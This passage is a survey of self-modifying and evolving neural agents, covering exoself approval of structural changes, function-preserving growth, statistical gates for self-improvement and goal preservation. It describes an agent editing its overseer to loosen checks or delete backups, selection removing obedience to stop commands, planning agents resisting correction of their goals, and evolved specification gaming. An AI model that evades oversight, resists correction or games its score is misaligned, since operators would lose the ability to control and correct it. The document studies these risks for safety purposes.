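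None of these systems is known to reach the highest degree for topology. An agent needs some knowledge of its own network to predict the effect of changing it, and Sher's "read_self_genotype" sensor would supply a description of that network. But to predict how a network of 64 neurons would behave with a 65th, the agent would also need a way to run or estimate the altered network before installing it.

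### What an outside approver can do

A request has one practical advantage over a growth rule, because another program can intervene before the change is made. Under Plantec's rule, a network of 64 neurons makes thousands of small random decisions at every time step. These are too many to review one by one, although an engineer could limit which connections the network may form. Occasional requests can be reviewed individually. In Sher's design, the exoself handles them and would add neurons to a live network "when asked by the NN itself".

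The exoself's simplest response is to refuse the change. The robot then keeps its current network, and the exoself doesn't need to understand what the change was for. It can enforce a maximum number of neurons, allow only one change an hour, or reject any change that connects a new actuator. But if accepted changes tend to raise the robot's score, training will favor requests that pass these checks, including requests that cause harm the checks don't measure.

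The exoself could also make the change on a copy and try it in a simulator first. The reliability of this test would depend heavily on the choice of trials. With Schmidgall's ant, ten trials that each disable one of the four limbs at random would miss the crucial limb about 6% of the time, while four trials, one for each limb, would always include it. The exoself would also have to keep the real network's structure fixed during the test, or it might approve a change to a network that no longer exists.

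The use Sher describes in most detail is undoing a change. In an imagined example, an agent that has learned to experiment with its own sensors, actuators and neurons deletes a large part of itself by mistake. The remaining parts lose synchronization and the whole network stops. It is too damaged to repair itself, so the exoself restores an earlier version. But this also restores the weights that produced the deletion request, so the same situation could lead to the same deletion. To prevent this, the exoself would have to record the changes it had undone and refuse them the next time.

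These safeguards work only if the network can't change the exoself. DXNN's actuators can write to a database, and the platform stores its genotypes in one. An actuator with access to those records could overwrite the version the exoself needs for recovery, without altering the exoself's code. Networks that rewrite source code could also alter that code, because the exoself is a program in the same Erlang system. In Sher's slides, the exoself recovers a network after a bad rewrite, but the slides don't mention anything that would prevent a rewrite from changing the exoself.

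One such edit could raise the limit on neurons, lower the pass mark for tests or delete the backups. The exoself would keep running its checks but approve changes it used to refuse. It might well approve this edit too, since lowering the pass mark has no immediate effect on how the robot drives. This can happen even if the network isn't targeting the exoself. If a looser check lets through more changes that raise the score, selection will favor networks that happen to have loosened it. A formal proof supports the same conclusion, that an acceptance test gives lasting protection only if the changes it judges can't alter the test. The exoself, its limits and its backups therefore have to be somewhere that none of the network's outputs can reach, such as a separate computer that accepts requests from the robot and nothing else.

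## How far behaviour can be predicted after a structural change

An outside approver, such as Sher's exoself, can refuse a harmful change only if it can predict what the altered network will do. The immediate effect is the easiest to predict. For some structural changes, simple algebra shows that the altered network gives the same output as the original for every sensor input. Prediction becomes harder as the altered network continues learning, and harder still if its structure changes again.

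### Changes that leave the output the same

Like GNARL's new links, a new neuron has no effect on a network's output if its outgoing weights start at zero. Researchers call this a function-preserving change.

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) describes two more function-preserving rules, one for widening a layer and one for adding a layer. Both build a larger network from a trained one, which resembles offspring mutation, but the networks in the experiments classified images and did not control agents.

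To widen a layer, the program copies a neuron and its incoming weights, then divides each outgoing weight equally among the copies. Suppose the foraging robot has a hidden neuron that produces 0.6 and feeds the right wheel's neuron through a weight of 0.8. The hidden neuron adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the wheel neuron's sum. After widening, two neurons each produce 0.6 and each has an outgoing weight of 0.4, so together they add 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. If the sensor readings change and the hidden neuron produces −0.3, both versions add −0.24. The outputs match for every reading and with any activation function.

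To add a layer, the program gives each new neuron a weight of 1 on one neuron in the layer below and 0 on the others. This preserves the output only if applying the activation function twice has the same effect as applying it once. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, has this property, but sigmoid and tanh do not, as *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) also notes. A sum of 0.9 remains 0.9 after one ReLU neuron or two. With tanh, it becomes 0.716 after one neuron and 0.615 after two. This second reduction is also why NEAT's insertion rule slowed the robot's wheel slightly.

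If a neuron copied in a live network feeds back into itself, the program also has to divide the loop's weight between the copies and give the new neuron the same stored value as the old one. Otherwise the outputs can differ from the next cycle onwards.

Chen and colleagues tested widening on Inception, an image classifier. They trained a version with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, widened it to the standard size and continued training. It came close to its final accuracy after about 3 million batches of images. A standard-sized network that started from random weights needed about 5 million batches to reach the same accuracy.

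### The same output, but different learning

Two networks that produce the same output can still learn differently. Suppose a training program changes each of the robot's outgoing weights by learning rate × error × signal and leaves the incoming weights alone. If the right wheel's sum is 0.5 too low, the learning rate is 0.1 and the hidden neuron's signal is 0.6, each outgoing weight to that wheel rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03. In the original network, this raises the wheel's sum by 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018. The widened network has two such weights, so its sum rises by 0.036, twice as much.

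Exact copies are also of limited use, because two neurons with identical weights receive identical corrections and never learn to do different things. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the copies, unless the training method already introduces enough randomness. With the noise, the larger network matches the original only approximately.

Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2022), in *GradMax*, studied how a new neuron's starting weights affect its later learning. In gradient training, the first corrections to these weights are proportional to:

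- **Outgoing weight:** error × the new neuron's output
- **Incoming weight:** error × outgoing weight × input × slope of the activation function

If a new neuron's outgoing weights start at zero, only they can change at first. If the incoming weights of a tanh neuron start at zero, its output is zero, so only the incoming weights can change at first. If both start at zero, neither ever changes, and the neuron never affects the network's output. A logistic sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 when it has no input, so setting its incoming weights to zero would not preserve the network's output unless the designer shifted the function.

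To speed up learning, GradMax sets a new neuron's incoming weights to zero and calculates the outgoing weights that, for their size, make the first corrections as large as possible. An engineer who wanted a live robot to change slowly could choose small outgoing weights instead.

Evci and colleagues compared two ways to set a new neuron's starting weights: GradMax and random selection. They took saved copies of a partly trained network, added one neuron by each method, and trained both versions for another 500 steps. Neither addition changed the network's output at first, but the GradMax version consistently had the lower training error afterwards. An outside program added the neurons, and the networks learned to imitate another network instead of controlling an agent.

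Comparing outputs before and after a function-preserving change will never reveal a problem, because the outputs are the same by design. If an exoself approved structural changes on that test alone, it would approve every silent neuron, including one whose weights later changed through learning so that the robot drove into people. The exoself would have to repeat its tests as the new weights grew, or limit how much those weights could change between tests.

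The final topology isn't enough to predict the result either, because how a network reached it sometimes matters. In a small test by Evci and colleagues, networks that grew from five hidden neurons to ten ended with higher error than a network that had ten from the start. In a larger test, networks grown from 25 to 50 hidden neurons with GradMax matched the network trained at full size. Growth also did no lasting harm in the Inception experiment.

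### Scaling mutations by their effect on the output

If a change can't leave the output the same, a program can try to keep the difference small. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) does this for weight mutations in offspring. A random change that barely affects the output when made to one weight can affect it enormously when made to another, especially in a deep network or one with loops.

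Their method first records the parent's inputs while it performs its task. It then calculates how steeply each output would change if each weight changed slightly, and combines these slopes into a sensitivity for each weight:

s = √( Σₖ ( (1/I) × Σᵢ |∂yₖ(xᵢ)/∂w| )² )

Here w is the weight, xᵢ is one of I recorded inputs, and yₖ is one of the network's outputs. The program draws a random change δ for each weight and divides it by s before applying it.

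Lehman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has two outputs, y₀ = 100w₀x₀ and y₁ = 0.1w₁x₁. If both inputs are 1 and both weights change by 0.01, the outputs change by 1 and 0.001. The method divides each weight change by its sensitivity, which is 100 for w₀ and 0.1 for w₁. The weights then change by 0.0001 and 0.1, and both outputs change by 0.01.

Calculating the slope's absolute value for every recorded input is slow. A faster variant adds up the slopes without taking absolute values, but positive and negative slopes can cancel. If x₀ is 1 in one recording and −1 in another, the slopes for w₀ are 100 and −100, so its estimated sensitivity is zero even though it is the most sensitive weight. Another variant estimates sensitivity from second derivatives. A simpler method, called rescaling, uses no slopes and shrinks or enlarges the whole mutation until the output differs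 from the parent's by a chosen amount.

The experiments compared these methods with ordinary random mutation, with 20 runs per method in most tasks and 30 in the last.

| Task | Network | Result compared with ordinary mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a four-bit sequence has an odd number of ones | Recurrent, about 1,300 parameters | All three gradient variants were faster |
| Drive a robot through a maze | 16 hidden layers, 1,266 parameters | Second-derivative variant was faster; summed variant was no better; rescaling did poorly |
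| Same maze, larger networks | 32 to 101 layers, up to about a million parameters | Summed variant solved more runs, and also beat the second-derivative variant |
| Maze seen from above, as images | 17 layers, 25,805 parameters | Summed and second-derivative variants were faster |
| Maze seen in first-person 3D | Similar, 20,573 parameters | Summed and second-derivative variants solved more runs |

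In the first task, Lehman and colleagues also mutated the finished solutions 50 times with each method. Mutants made with the gradient methods kept significantly more of their parent's performance, whichever method had evolved the parent. This is direct evidence that the scaling makes mutations less disruptive. But the best variant differed between tasks, and the researchers could not tell in advance which would work.

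The method does not cover structural changes, because every network in these experiments kept its topology. Parts of it could perhaps be adapted to adding connections. A missing connection behaves like one with a weight of zero, so a program could calculate how sensitive the network's output is to that weight and choose a suitably small starting value. Deletion is harder to soften, because removing a connection with a weight of 2 changes that weight by 2 at once. Replacing a neuron's tanh with a sine can't be treated as a small change to a weight.

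Rescaling measures how much a mutation changes a network's outputs, and the same measure would work for any structural change that keeps the same sensors and actuators. The program runs the parent's recorded inputs through both the parent and the changed network, sums the squared differences between their outputs and divides by the number of inputs. For the single reading in the worked neuron insertion, the result is about 0.001 with NEAT's weights and 1.26 with the pair of weights that reversed the wheel. An exoself could reject any change whose result exceeded a set limit.

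Such a limit would still be a weak guarantee. The recordings cover only what the parent encountered, and a mutant that turns slightly differently may reach places the parent never visited. Small differences can also accumulate over hundreds of mutations. "Safe" in the method's name means that the offspring's outputs stay close to its parent's, so the offspring of a dangerous parent would probably be dangerous too.

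### Learning guarantees and the reachable family

A guarantee about behaviour in new situations has to cover every network the system might turn into, since growth and learning can take it far from the tested one. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, worked out when such a guarantee is possible. They published it in a journal as *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2026).

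The result depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of yes-or-no rules is. It is the size of the largest set of cases on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the robot turns whenever the smell is stronger than some threshold, a single reading of 0.5 can produce either answer, depending on the threshold. But no threshold makes the robot turn at a weaker reading, such as 0.3, and not at a stronger one, such as 0.7, so this family has a VC dimension of 1. If the robot instead turns only when the smell is between a lower and an upper threshold, the family can produce all four patterns on two readings. It can't make the robot turn at the lowest and highest of three readings but not at the middle one, so its VC dimension is 2.

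A family of networks that can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers on the training cases can fit them perfectly even if the correct answers are random, so a perfect fit by such a family is no evidence of success on new cases. Similar measures of this capacity to fit exist for networks that output numbers.

Wang and colleagues consider an agent that modifies itself whenever it can prove that the change raises its score. This is self-triggered change of the highest degree, with the agent evaluating each change before making it. Their theorem concerns every version the agent could reach in this way. A guarantee that holds for any source of data is possible exactly when some finite number K satisfies:

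VC(H) ≤ K for every reachable H

Here H is the family of functions that one version of the agent could learn. The proof has two directions:

- **If there is a limit K,** the number of training examples needed is roughly (K + ln(1/δ))/ε², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the acceptable excess error and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. This number doesn't depend on how many times the agent modifies itself.
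- **If there is no limit,** the agent can reach families with a VC dimension above any number k. A known lower bound shows that learning from such a family can require at least about k/ε examples. Whatever number of examples an engineer prepares, the agent could reach a version that needs more.

Architectural changes are a special case. For each topology Z, H(Z) is the set of all functions the network can compute with some choice of weights. Changing the topology affects learning only by changing this set, so the same theorem applies. Growth that preserves the network's current function can still be harmful in the long run, because adding a silent neuron can enlarge the set of functions the network may learn later.

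The argument depends on which topologies are reachable, not on who makes the change, so it applies to both live mutation and a line of offspring if the other assumptions hold. *Neuroplastic Expansion* meets the condition on reachable topologies because its designers fix the largest possible network in advance.

A finite bound on a network's VC dimension can still be far too high to be useful. For ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues use an upper bound of cW ln W, where W is the number of parameters and c is a constant. With c = 1, the bound for a network with 4,096 weights is about 34,000, and a tight guarantee would require millions of examples.

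The theorem also allows for a network without a guarantee to perform well. Large deep networks often do well on new data even though standard bounds guarantee almost nothing about their performance. Wang and colleagues reply that one large network may do well, but an agent that expands hundreds of times accumulates risk. That is plausible, though their evidence is a small experiment with polynomial models.

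They also prove that some agents will grow until they lose the guarantee. These agents' scores always reward extra capacity, and they can always find a change that adds capacity and still fits the current data. Many real systems don't fit this description. DXNN, for example, penalizes networks with more neurons.

### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose two checks to keep an agent within the limit. An engineer sets aside a collection of validation cases that the training program does not use. The system accepts a change only if it passes both checks:

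1. **Validation:** error_V(new) ≤ error_V(old) − (2ε_V + τ)
2. **Capacity:** the new network's functions all belong to a reference family, chosen in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

Here error_V is the proportion of validation cases a network gets wrong, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. The allowance ε_V covers the difference between validation error and true error, meaning the error rate on all cases from the same source:

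ε_V = c × √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of validation cases, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and c is a constant.

The factor of 2 allows for chance error in both measurements. The new network's true error may be up to ε_V higher than measured, and the old network's may be up to ε_V lower. If the measured error falls by 2ε_V + τ, the true error still falls by at least τ. With high probability, this holds for every accepted change, however many changes the system proposes.

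Suppose K = 50, there are 10,000 validation cases, the failure probability is 5% and the constant is 1. Then ε_V = √((50 + 3.0)/10,000) ≈ 0.073. A change must cut validation error by more than 2ε_V + τ, which is about 0.156 if the margin τ is 0.01. A network with a 30% error rate can therefore be replaced only by one with an error rate below about 14.4%. After that replacement, the gate will never accept another change, because the next network would need an error rate below zero.

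The gate is strict partly to guard against choosing a network from the reference family that does well on the validation cases by chance. A standard bound gives an allowance of only about 0.014 for one network chosen before anyone looks at those cases. The gate's larger allowance lets the system reuse the same cases indefinitely, as long as the engineer fixes the reference family and the thresholds before looking at them.

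The capacity limit of 50 in this example is also tight, since under the formula W ln W a network can have at most 17 weights. A ReLU network with 4,096 weights would need about 6.4 million validation cases to keep the allowance at 0.073.

### Why a cap on each topology isn't enough

Checking that each new topology has a VC dimension below K does not ensure that the whole family does, because many inflexible networks can together form a very flexible family. Suppose ten sensor readings each need a yes or a no, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. Now suppose there are 1,024 topologies with fixed weights, each of which produces a different pattern. Each topology has a VC dimension of zero, because it can produce only one pattern. A program that can choose among them can produce every pattern, so their union has a VC dimension of at least 10.

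When structural evolution keeps the topology that best fits the data, the topology itself stores information about the data, even if nobody trains the weights. If the number of candidate topologies is finite, the extra flexibility from choosing among them grows roughly with the logarithm of that number. If the number is unlimited, the union of their function classes can have an infinite VC dimension even though each class has a VC dimension of zero.

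Wang and colleagues use a single reference family to avoid this problem. In the 2025 version, however, their rule for neural networks collects every function that any network below a size limit can compute. They assume that this collection has the same limit as each separate network, which doesn't follow without further argument.

One way to close the gap is to define the largest permitted network and allow only topologies that fit inside it, with the same activation function at each position. A missing connection is then equivalent to one with a weight of zero, so the largest network can compute anything the smaller ones can. The engineer has to calculate K from the largest network, even if the robot currently uses only a few of its connections.

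### Two small experiments

The 2025 version reports two experiments, neither of which changed the topology of a neural network. In one, Wang and colleagues let a logistic model grow by raising the degree of its polynomial, up to degree 30. The model had 150 training cases and 60 validation cases, and 35% of the labels were deliberately wrong. Under the two-gate rule, the model changed a few times early on and then stopped, and its final test error was 0.350. It was 0.409 under a rule that allowed unlimited growth.

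With K = 31, 60 validation cases, a 5% failure probability and a constant of 1, a change would have to cut the error rate by more than 1.5, which is impossible. The experiment used a constant of 0.10, which lowers the requirement to about 0.15 plus the margin. The result suggests that a demanding validation check helps with noisy data, but it doesn't show that the theoretical bound is practical at this scale. The experiment also may not test the capacity check, since a degree-30 polynomial in one variable has only 31 coefficients.

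The other experiment kept the family of functions fixed and varied the length of training. Stopping training when the sum of the step sizes reached 2.5 kept the difference between training error and test error smaller than in a run of 50,000 steps. This result supports a limit on total training but provides no evidence about structural change.

### Where the guarantee stops applying

The theorem assumes that training cases, validation cases and future cases all come from the same fixed source. A robot breaks this assumption because its movements affect what it senses. If a new neuron makes the foraging robot explore corners it used to avoid, its future sensor readings will differ from the validation cases, which an older version may have collected. The guarantee also concerns average error, so an accepted change could reduce error in thousands of ordinary cases but increase it in a few dangerous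 ones. Proofs about a particular controller's outputs can avoid both problems for the range of inputs they cover.

The theory also concerns supervised learning, in which every case comes with a correct answer. Evolving agents often have only a total score, such as the amount of food collected. Recordings made before a sensor was installed also contain none of its readings, so the engineer would have to collect new validation cases before using the gate on a robot that had gained a color sensor.

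Wang and colleagues analyze one kind of change at a time. Besides architecture, they consider changes to the way the agent represents its data, the learning algorithm, the underlying computer and the procedure for choosing changes. A DXNN offspring, however, can gain a sensor, a neuron and a new learning rule in the same round. Wang and colleagues expect their condition to extend to such combinations, but they warn that a separate limit on each kind of change won't be enough, since two modest changes can add much more capacity together than either does alone. They leave open how to calculate a useful joint limit.

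### Protecting the gate

Like the exoself's checks, the two-gate rule gives no lasting protection if the agent can change it. With the gate in place, the reachable family contains only versions under the capacity limit. Suppose one change reduces validation error by the required amount, keeps the network under that limit, and deletes both checks. The change passes the gate, and every version the agent could have reached without a gate becomes reachable again. If those versions have no common capacity limit, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

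Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in their architectural theorem by assuming that the procedure for approving changes stays fixed. In practice, the limit K, the thresholds and the validation cases need the same isolation as the exoself's limits and backups. The validation cases need protection mainly against alteration, because an agent that replaced them with easier cases could get almost any change accepted. Reading them would not break the guarantee that each accepted change reduces true error, since the allowance already covers every function in the reference family.

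### Gates that accept more changes

A gate that rejects nearly every improvement is safe but not very useful. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) require statistical evidence, instead of a formal proof, that each change is an improvement, and they divide a fixed risk budget across the whole series of changes.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared several gates for accepting or rejecting changes that agents based on language models proposed to themselves. These agents changed their instructions, memory and workflows, not a network's topology. The researchers tested each gate on 900 proposals across three benchmarks and two models. Under a greedy gate, which accepts any update that raises the validation score, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates brought no real improvement on separate test cases.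 The figure for their own gate, TRUST, was 2.78%. One version of Wu and colleagues' gate accepted no proposals, and another accepted three.

TRUST improved the agents' final scores by an average of 24.8 percentage points and the greedy gate by 23.6, so accepting many bad updates lowered the final scores only slightly. But scores fell much further along the way under the greedy gate, where an agent's biggest fall from an earlier peak averaged almost 5 points, compared with 0.05 under TRUST. These falls would matter more for a live robot than for a benchmark, because people are near the robot while it performs badly.

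TRUST achieved this by using a weaker guarantee. With the settings in these experiments, the theory ensures only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates lower the true score by 10 points or more. A simpler gate called PACE, which controls the risk of each decision separately, accepted even fewer bad updates but produced smaller gains.

No gate can remove this trade-off completely if updates can be arbitrary programs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a gate that always reaches a decision can't accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs an update that contains a copy of the gate and runs that copy on itself. The update performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The result also holds for gates that make random choices, even if they are allowed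 to be wrong up to a third of the time.

This result applies to Sher's idea of networks that rewrite their own source code, because such code could include a copy of the gate. It doesn't apply in the same way to a small network that runs for a fixed number of cycles. If the number of candidates and the length of each test are limited, a program can test every candidate and find one that improves the test score.

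But a better test score doesn't always mean better behaviour. Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates that each raise the limited score and lower the true one. For example, a foraging robot judged on two-minute trials might collect food faster after each change but also wear out its motors sooner. Each change would pass the test but reduce the total food the robot collects over its working life.

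## Whether an agent's goals and obedience survive

Operators can lose control of an agent through selection on an imperfect score, without anyone deciding that the agent should stop serving their goal. For example, a foraging robot might pass every test but collect less food over its working life. Operators could also lose control of an agent that plans, if it chooses a change to itself that suits a different goal or resists a change they want to make. Most theory about self-modification concerns planning agents, while almost all the experiments on structural mutation concern selection.

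### Why a planning agent would protect its goals

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. A system that pursues goals will tend to model its own operation and improve itself. It will then tend to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, which scores every outcome by how desirable it is. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess program that must also play checkers and has to weigh one game against the other.

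A system with a utility function has a reason to keep it. Suppose the foraging robot could plan and considered a change that would make it prefer sitting in bright light to collecting food. It would judge the change by its present goal, predict that its altered self would collect less food, and reject the change. Omohundro concluded that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification, but also discussed exceptions that would want to change theirs.

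*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves one version of this argument, showing that an agent will not choose to change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain.

### Present goals or future goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the argument holds only for agents that calculate the value of a change in a particular way. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function or policy that the agent will use from the next step on. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action from everything the agent has done and observed so far.

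They define three kinds of agent by the value Q that each assigns to an action:

- **Hedonistic:** Q = E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γV(h, π)]
- **Ignorant:** Q = E[uₜ(h) + γVₜ(h, π)]
- **Realistic:** Q = E[uₜ(h) + γVₜ(h, πₜ₊₁)]

Here h is the history including the result of the action, and E is the average over possible results. The present utility function is uₜ, and uₜ₊₁ is the one the action installs. V is the value of everything that follows, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then, while the other two use the present utility function throughout. Only the realistic agent takes into account that its later actions will come from the new policy, πₜ₊₁, instead of the present one, π.

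Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose its reward averages 0.6 per step while it plays well, but would average only 0.1 after the change because its moves would no longer depend on the game. Suppose the agent can make the change alongside one ordinary move, and γ is 0.9, so a constant score of x per step is worth x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x.

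| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × (10 × 0.1) = 1.5 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent sees no difference because it wrongly expects to keep playing well after the change, so it could damage itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each result. For the realistic agent, they prove that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy it installs will also act optimally by the original utility function in the situations the agent actually reaches. The agent can still rewrite its code, for instance to run faster. In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had discussed an equivalent way of valuing actions in work on agents that can replace their own programs.

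The theorem does not rule out an agent tampering with its inputs. A realistic chess agent would keep its utility function, but it might alter the chessboard program to report wins. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion to their work on self-modification, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied agents that can alter their own inputs and whose code the environment can read and write. The ability to alter inputs undermined the goals of three of their four kinds of agent, all except the one that seeks knowledge.

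Keeping a goal is also different from obeying an operator. If the designers gave the realistic agent a faulty utility function and later tried to correct it, the agent would resist, because the correction would score badly by the faulty function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that a realistic agent might remove its own ability to learn new values or to explore, if either ability lowered its expected score.

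### Why this barely applies to random mutation

A realistic agent keeps its goal because it predicts the effect of each change and rejects the harmful ones. Random mutation, as in DXNN, does not include this check. The foraging robot's network also contains no statement of its goal, only weights that turn smell readings into wheel speeds. The program that runs evolution counts the food collected. If a mutation makes the robot drive away from food, the network has no mechanism for comparing the new behavior with the old, or for resisting an engineer who wants to reverse the mutation.

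Growth under a fixed rule also falls outside the theory. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent using a standard learning method follows a single policy throughout its life, because the policy already covers how experience changes its actions. By the same reasoning, the networks of Plantec and colleagues rewire themselves without modifying their policy, because the rule that changes their connections stays fixed for life.

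The argument would apply fully to an agent that predicts the effects of possible changes to itself and compares them before choosing one. No known system does this for its own topology. A network with a trained output that requests structural changes is an intermediate case. Training could produce requests that happen to preserve some behavior, but they would persist because they raised the score, not because the network had compared one goal with another.

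### How selection exploits a bad score

Selection keeps whatever scores well, even if it isn't what the experimenter intended. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, uses categories from earlier work on AI accidents to distinguish two faults in a score. A score may reward the right result but ignore damage done along the way, as when a robot knocks over a vase while driving to its destination. Or the score may be highest for behavior that doesn't achieve the intended result. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for each mess it cleans up could make new messes to clean up.

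*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of the second fault. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures whose bodies and neural networks both changed between generations. He wanted them to walk, so he scored their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, because a long fall produces a high speed. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed.

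Closing one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump, scoring each by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The new winners were long poles with a heavy head, which kicked off and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better, and Krcah discovered the trick only when he watched them move.

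In another experiment, Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved neural networks that were meant to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by reversing its response after each reward, without identifying the object. They fixed the problem by randomizing the order. A check for useless structure would not have caught it, because these networks were unusually small.

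These accounts show that scores can fail in many kinds of task, and Lehman and colleagues consider this probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises people. Layzell's evolved circuits, which earned points by amplifying nearby radio signals, are an example from physical hardware. The accounts can't show how often scores fail, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 from 90 submissions.

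Structural mutation can make an adequate score inadequate by adding a sensor or actuator. Suppose the foraging robot earns a point each time it picks up food with a built-in scoop that it can't empty. The score matches the number of pieces collected. If an offspring gains a gripper that can remove food from the scoop, it could pick up the same piece a hundred times and earn a hundred points. An engineer who reviewed the score for the parent would have to review it again for the offspring.

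### How a robot could stop obeying

Selection could also remove obedience if obedience lowers the score. Suppose the foraging robot receives its stop command through a sensor, and a set of connections in its network stops the wheels. Operators command every robot to stop for a tenth of its scored run. Robots that obey collect 18 pieces of food, while a mutant without those connections keeps driving and collects 20. If robots leave offspring in proportion to the food they collect, robots that ignore the command will grow from 1% of the population to half of it in about 44 generations. This can happen even if nobody rewards disobedience and no robot represents the command as an obstacle.

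If operators never use the command during scored runs, obeying it has no effect on the robot's score, so mutations that break the connections can accumulate by chance. The operators might discover the loss only when they need the robot to stop.

Designers could give a score of zero to any robot that fails to stop, but this protects obedience only in the circumstances they test. Lehman and colleagues describe evolved programs that behaved differently under test from how they behaved elsewhere. A switch that cuts power to the motors without passing through the network is more dependable, because no structural mutation can disable it. But if the switch is a button on the robot's back, robots that keep away from people will lose less time to stops and collect more food. A remote switch with enough range would avoid this problem.

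### How serious researchers think the problem is

Published experiments contain few accidents, but Lehman explains why this is weak evidence of safety. A typical simulated world contains only walls, a robot and the objects needed for its task, so there is nothing else to damage. When researchers move an evolved controller into a real robot, they usually copy the simple simulated surroundings and supervise a short trial. Lehman thinks the risk of accidental harm will grow as evolved systems have more effect on the real world, though it may remain minor in many fields. The risk is harder to manage when evolution runs on the robots themselves, as in odNEAT, because bad controllers are then tried out near people instead of in a simulator.

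Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, mainly ask whether people can predictably direct an open-ended search, one meant to keep producing new things with no final target, without losing what makes it useful. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) takes a firmer position, arguing that guidance which suits an early stage may stop working later and that the system's objectives may themselves change over its lifetime, so people would have to keep revising their controls. This concern applies more to a population in which fitness depends on the other agents, as it did for Sher's ambushing predators, than to a robot with a fixed food score.

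Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give the strongest warning in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and think such systems may soon emerge. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control.

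The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives several reasons for concern about evolving AI. Harm doesn't require high intelligence, since even the simple rabies virus manipulates its hosts. AI systems can also pass on what they have learned and improve by design, so they could evolve faster than organisms. Above all, any imperfect control on reproduction selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

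For example, suppose 1,000 robots ignore the stop command, and ten of them have a form of the fault that is hard to detect. An inspection catches 99% of the ordinary cases but only half of the hard ones. About ten ordinary cases and five hard ones remain, so the hard form's share of the faulty robots rises from 1% to about a third. If the survivors multiply back to 1,000 and go through the same inspection, it catches only about 83% of them, and 96% of those it misses have the hard form. The effect depends on the survivors reproducing, so an engineer could prevent it by discarding the whole lineage after the first inspection, including relatives that had passed.

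### The breeder's reply

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection alone does not make evolution dangerous. Natural selection in its minimal sense requires only variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, and dog breeding meets all three conditions. In the wild, animals that preserve themselves and gather resources nearly always leave more offspring, but under breeding the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. People have bred many dogs to be meek by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. Biologists usually define domestication by control of reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich think current AI systems meet that definition.

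On this view, an engineer running DXNN is a breeder, who sets the fitness score, uses the program to choose which genotypes to copy, and can stop the run. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could pose a grave danger.

Müller and colleagues object that farmers mostly selected for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easily people can control an animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could reduce the advantage that keeps people in control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have improved for decades, and now far exceed human players, without becoming harder to control. This shows that greater ability doesn't always lead to disobedience, but a chess program can only output moves, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can gain new actuators or use a wide range of software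 tools.

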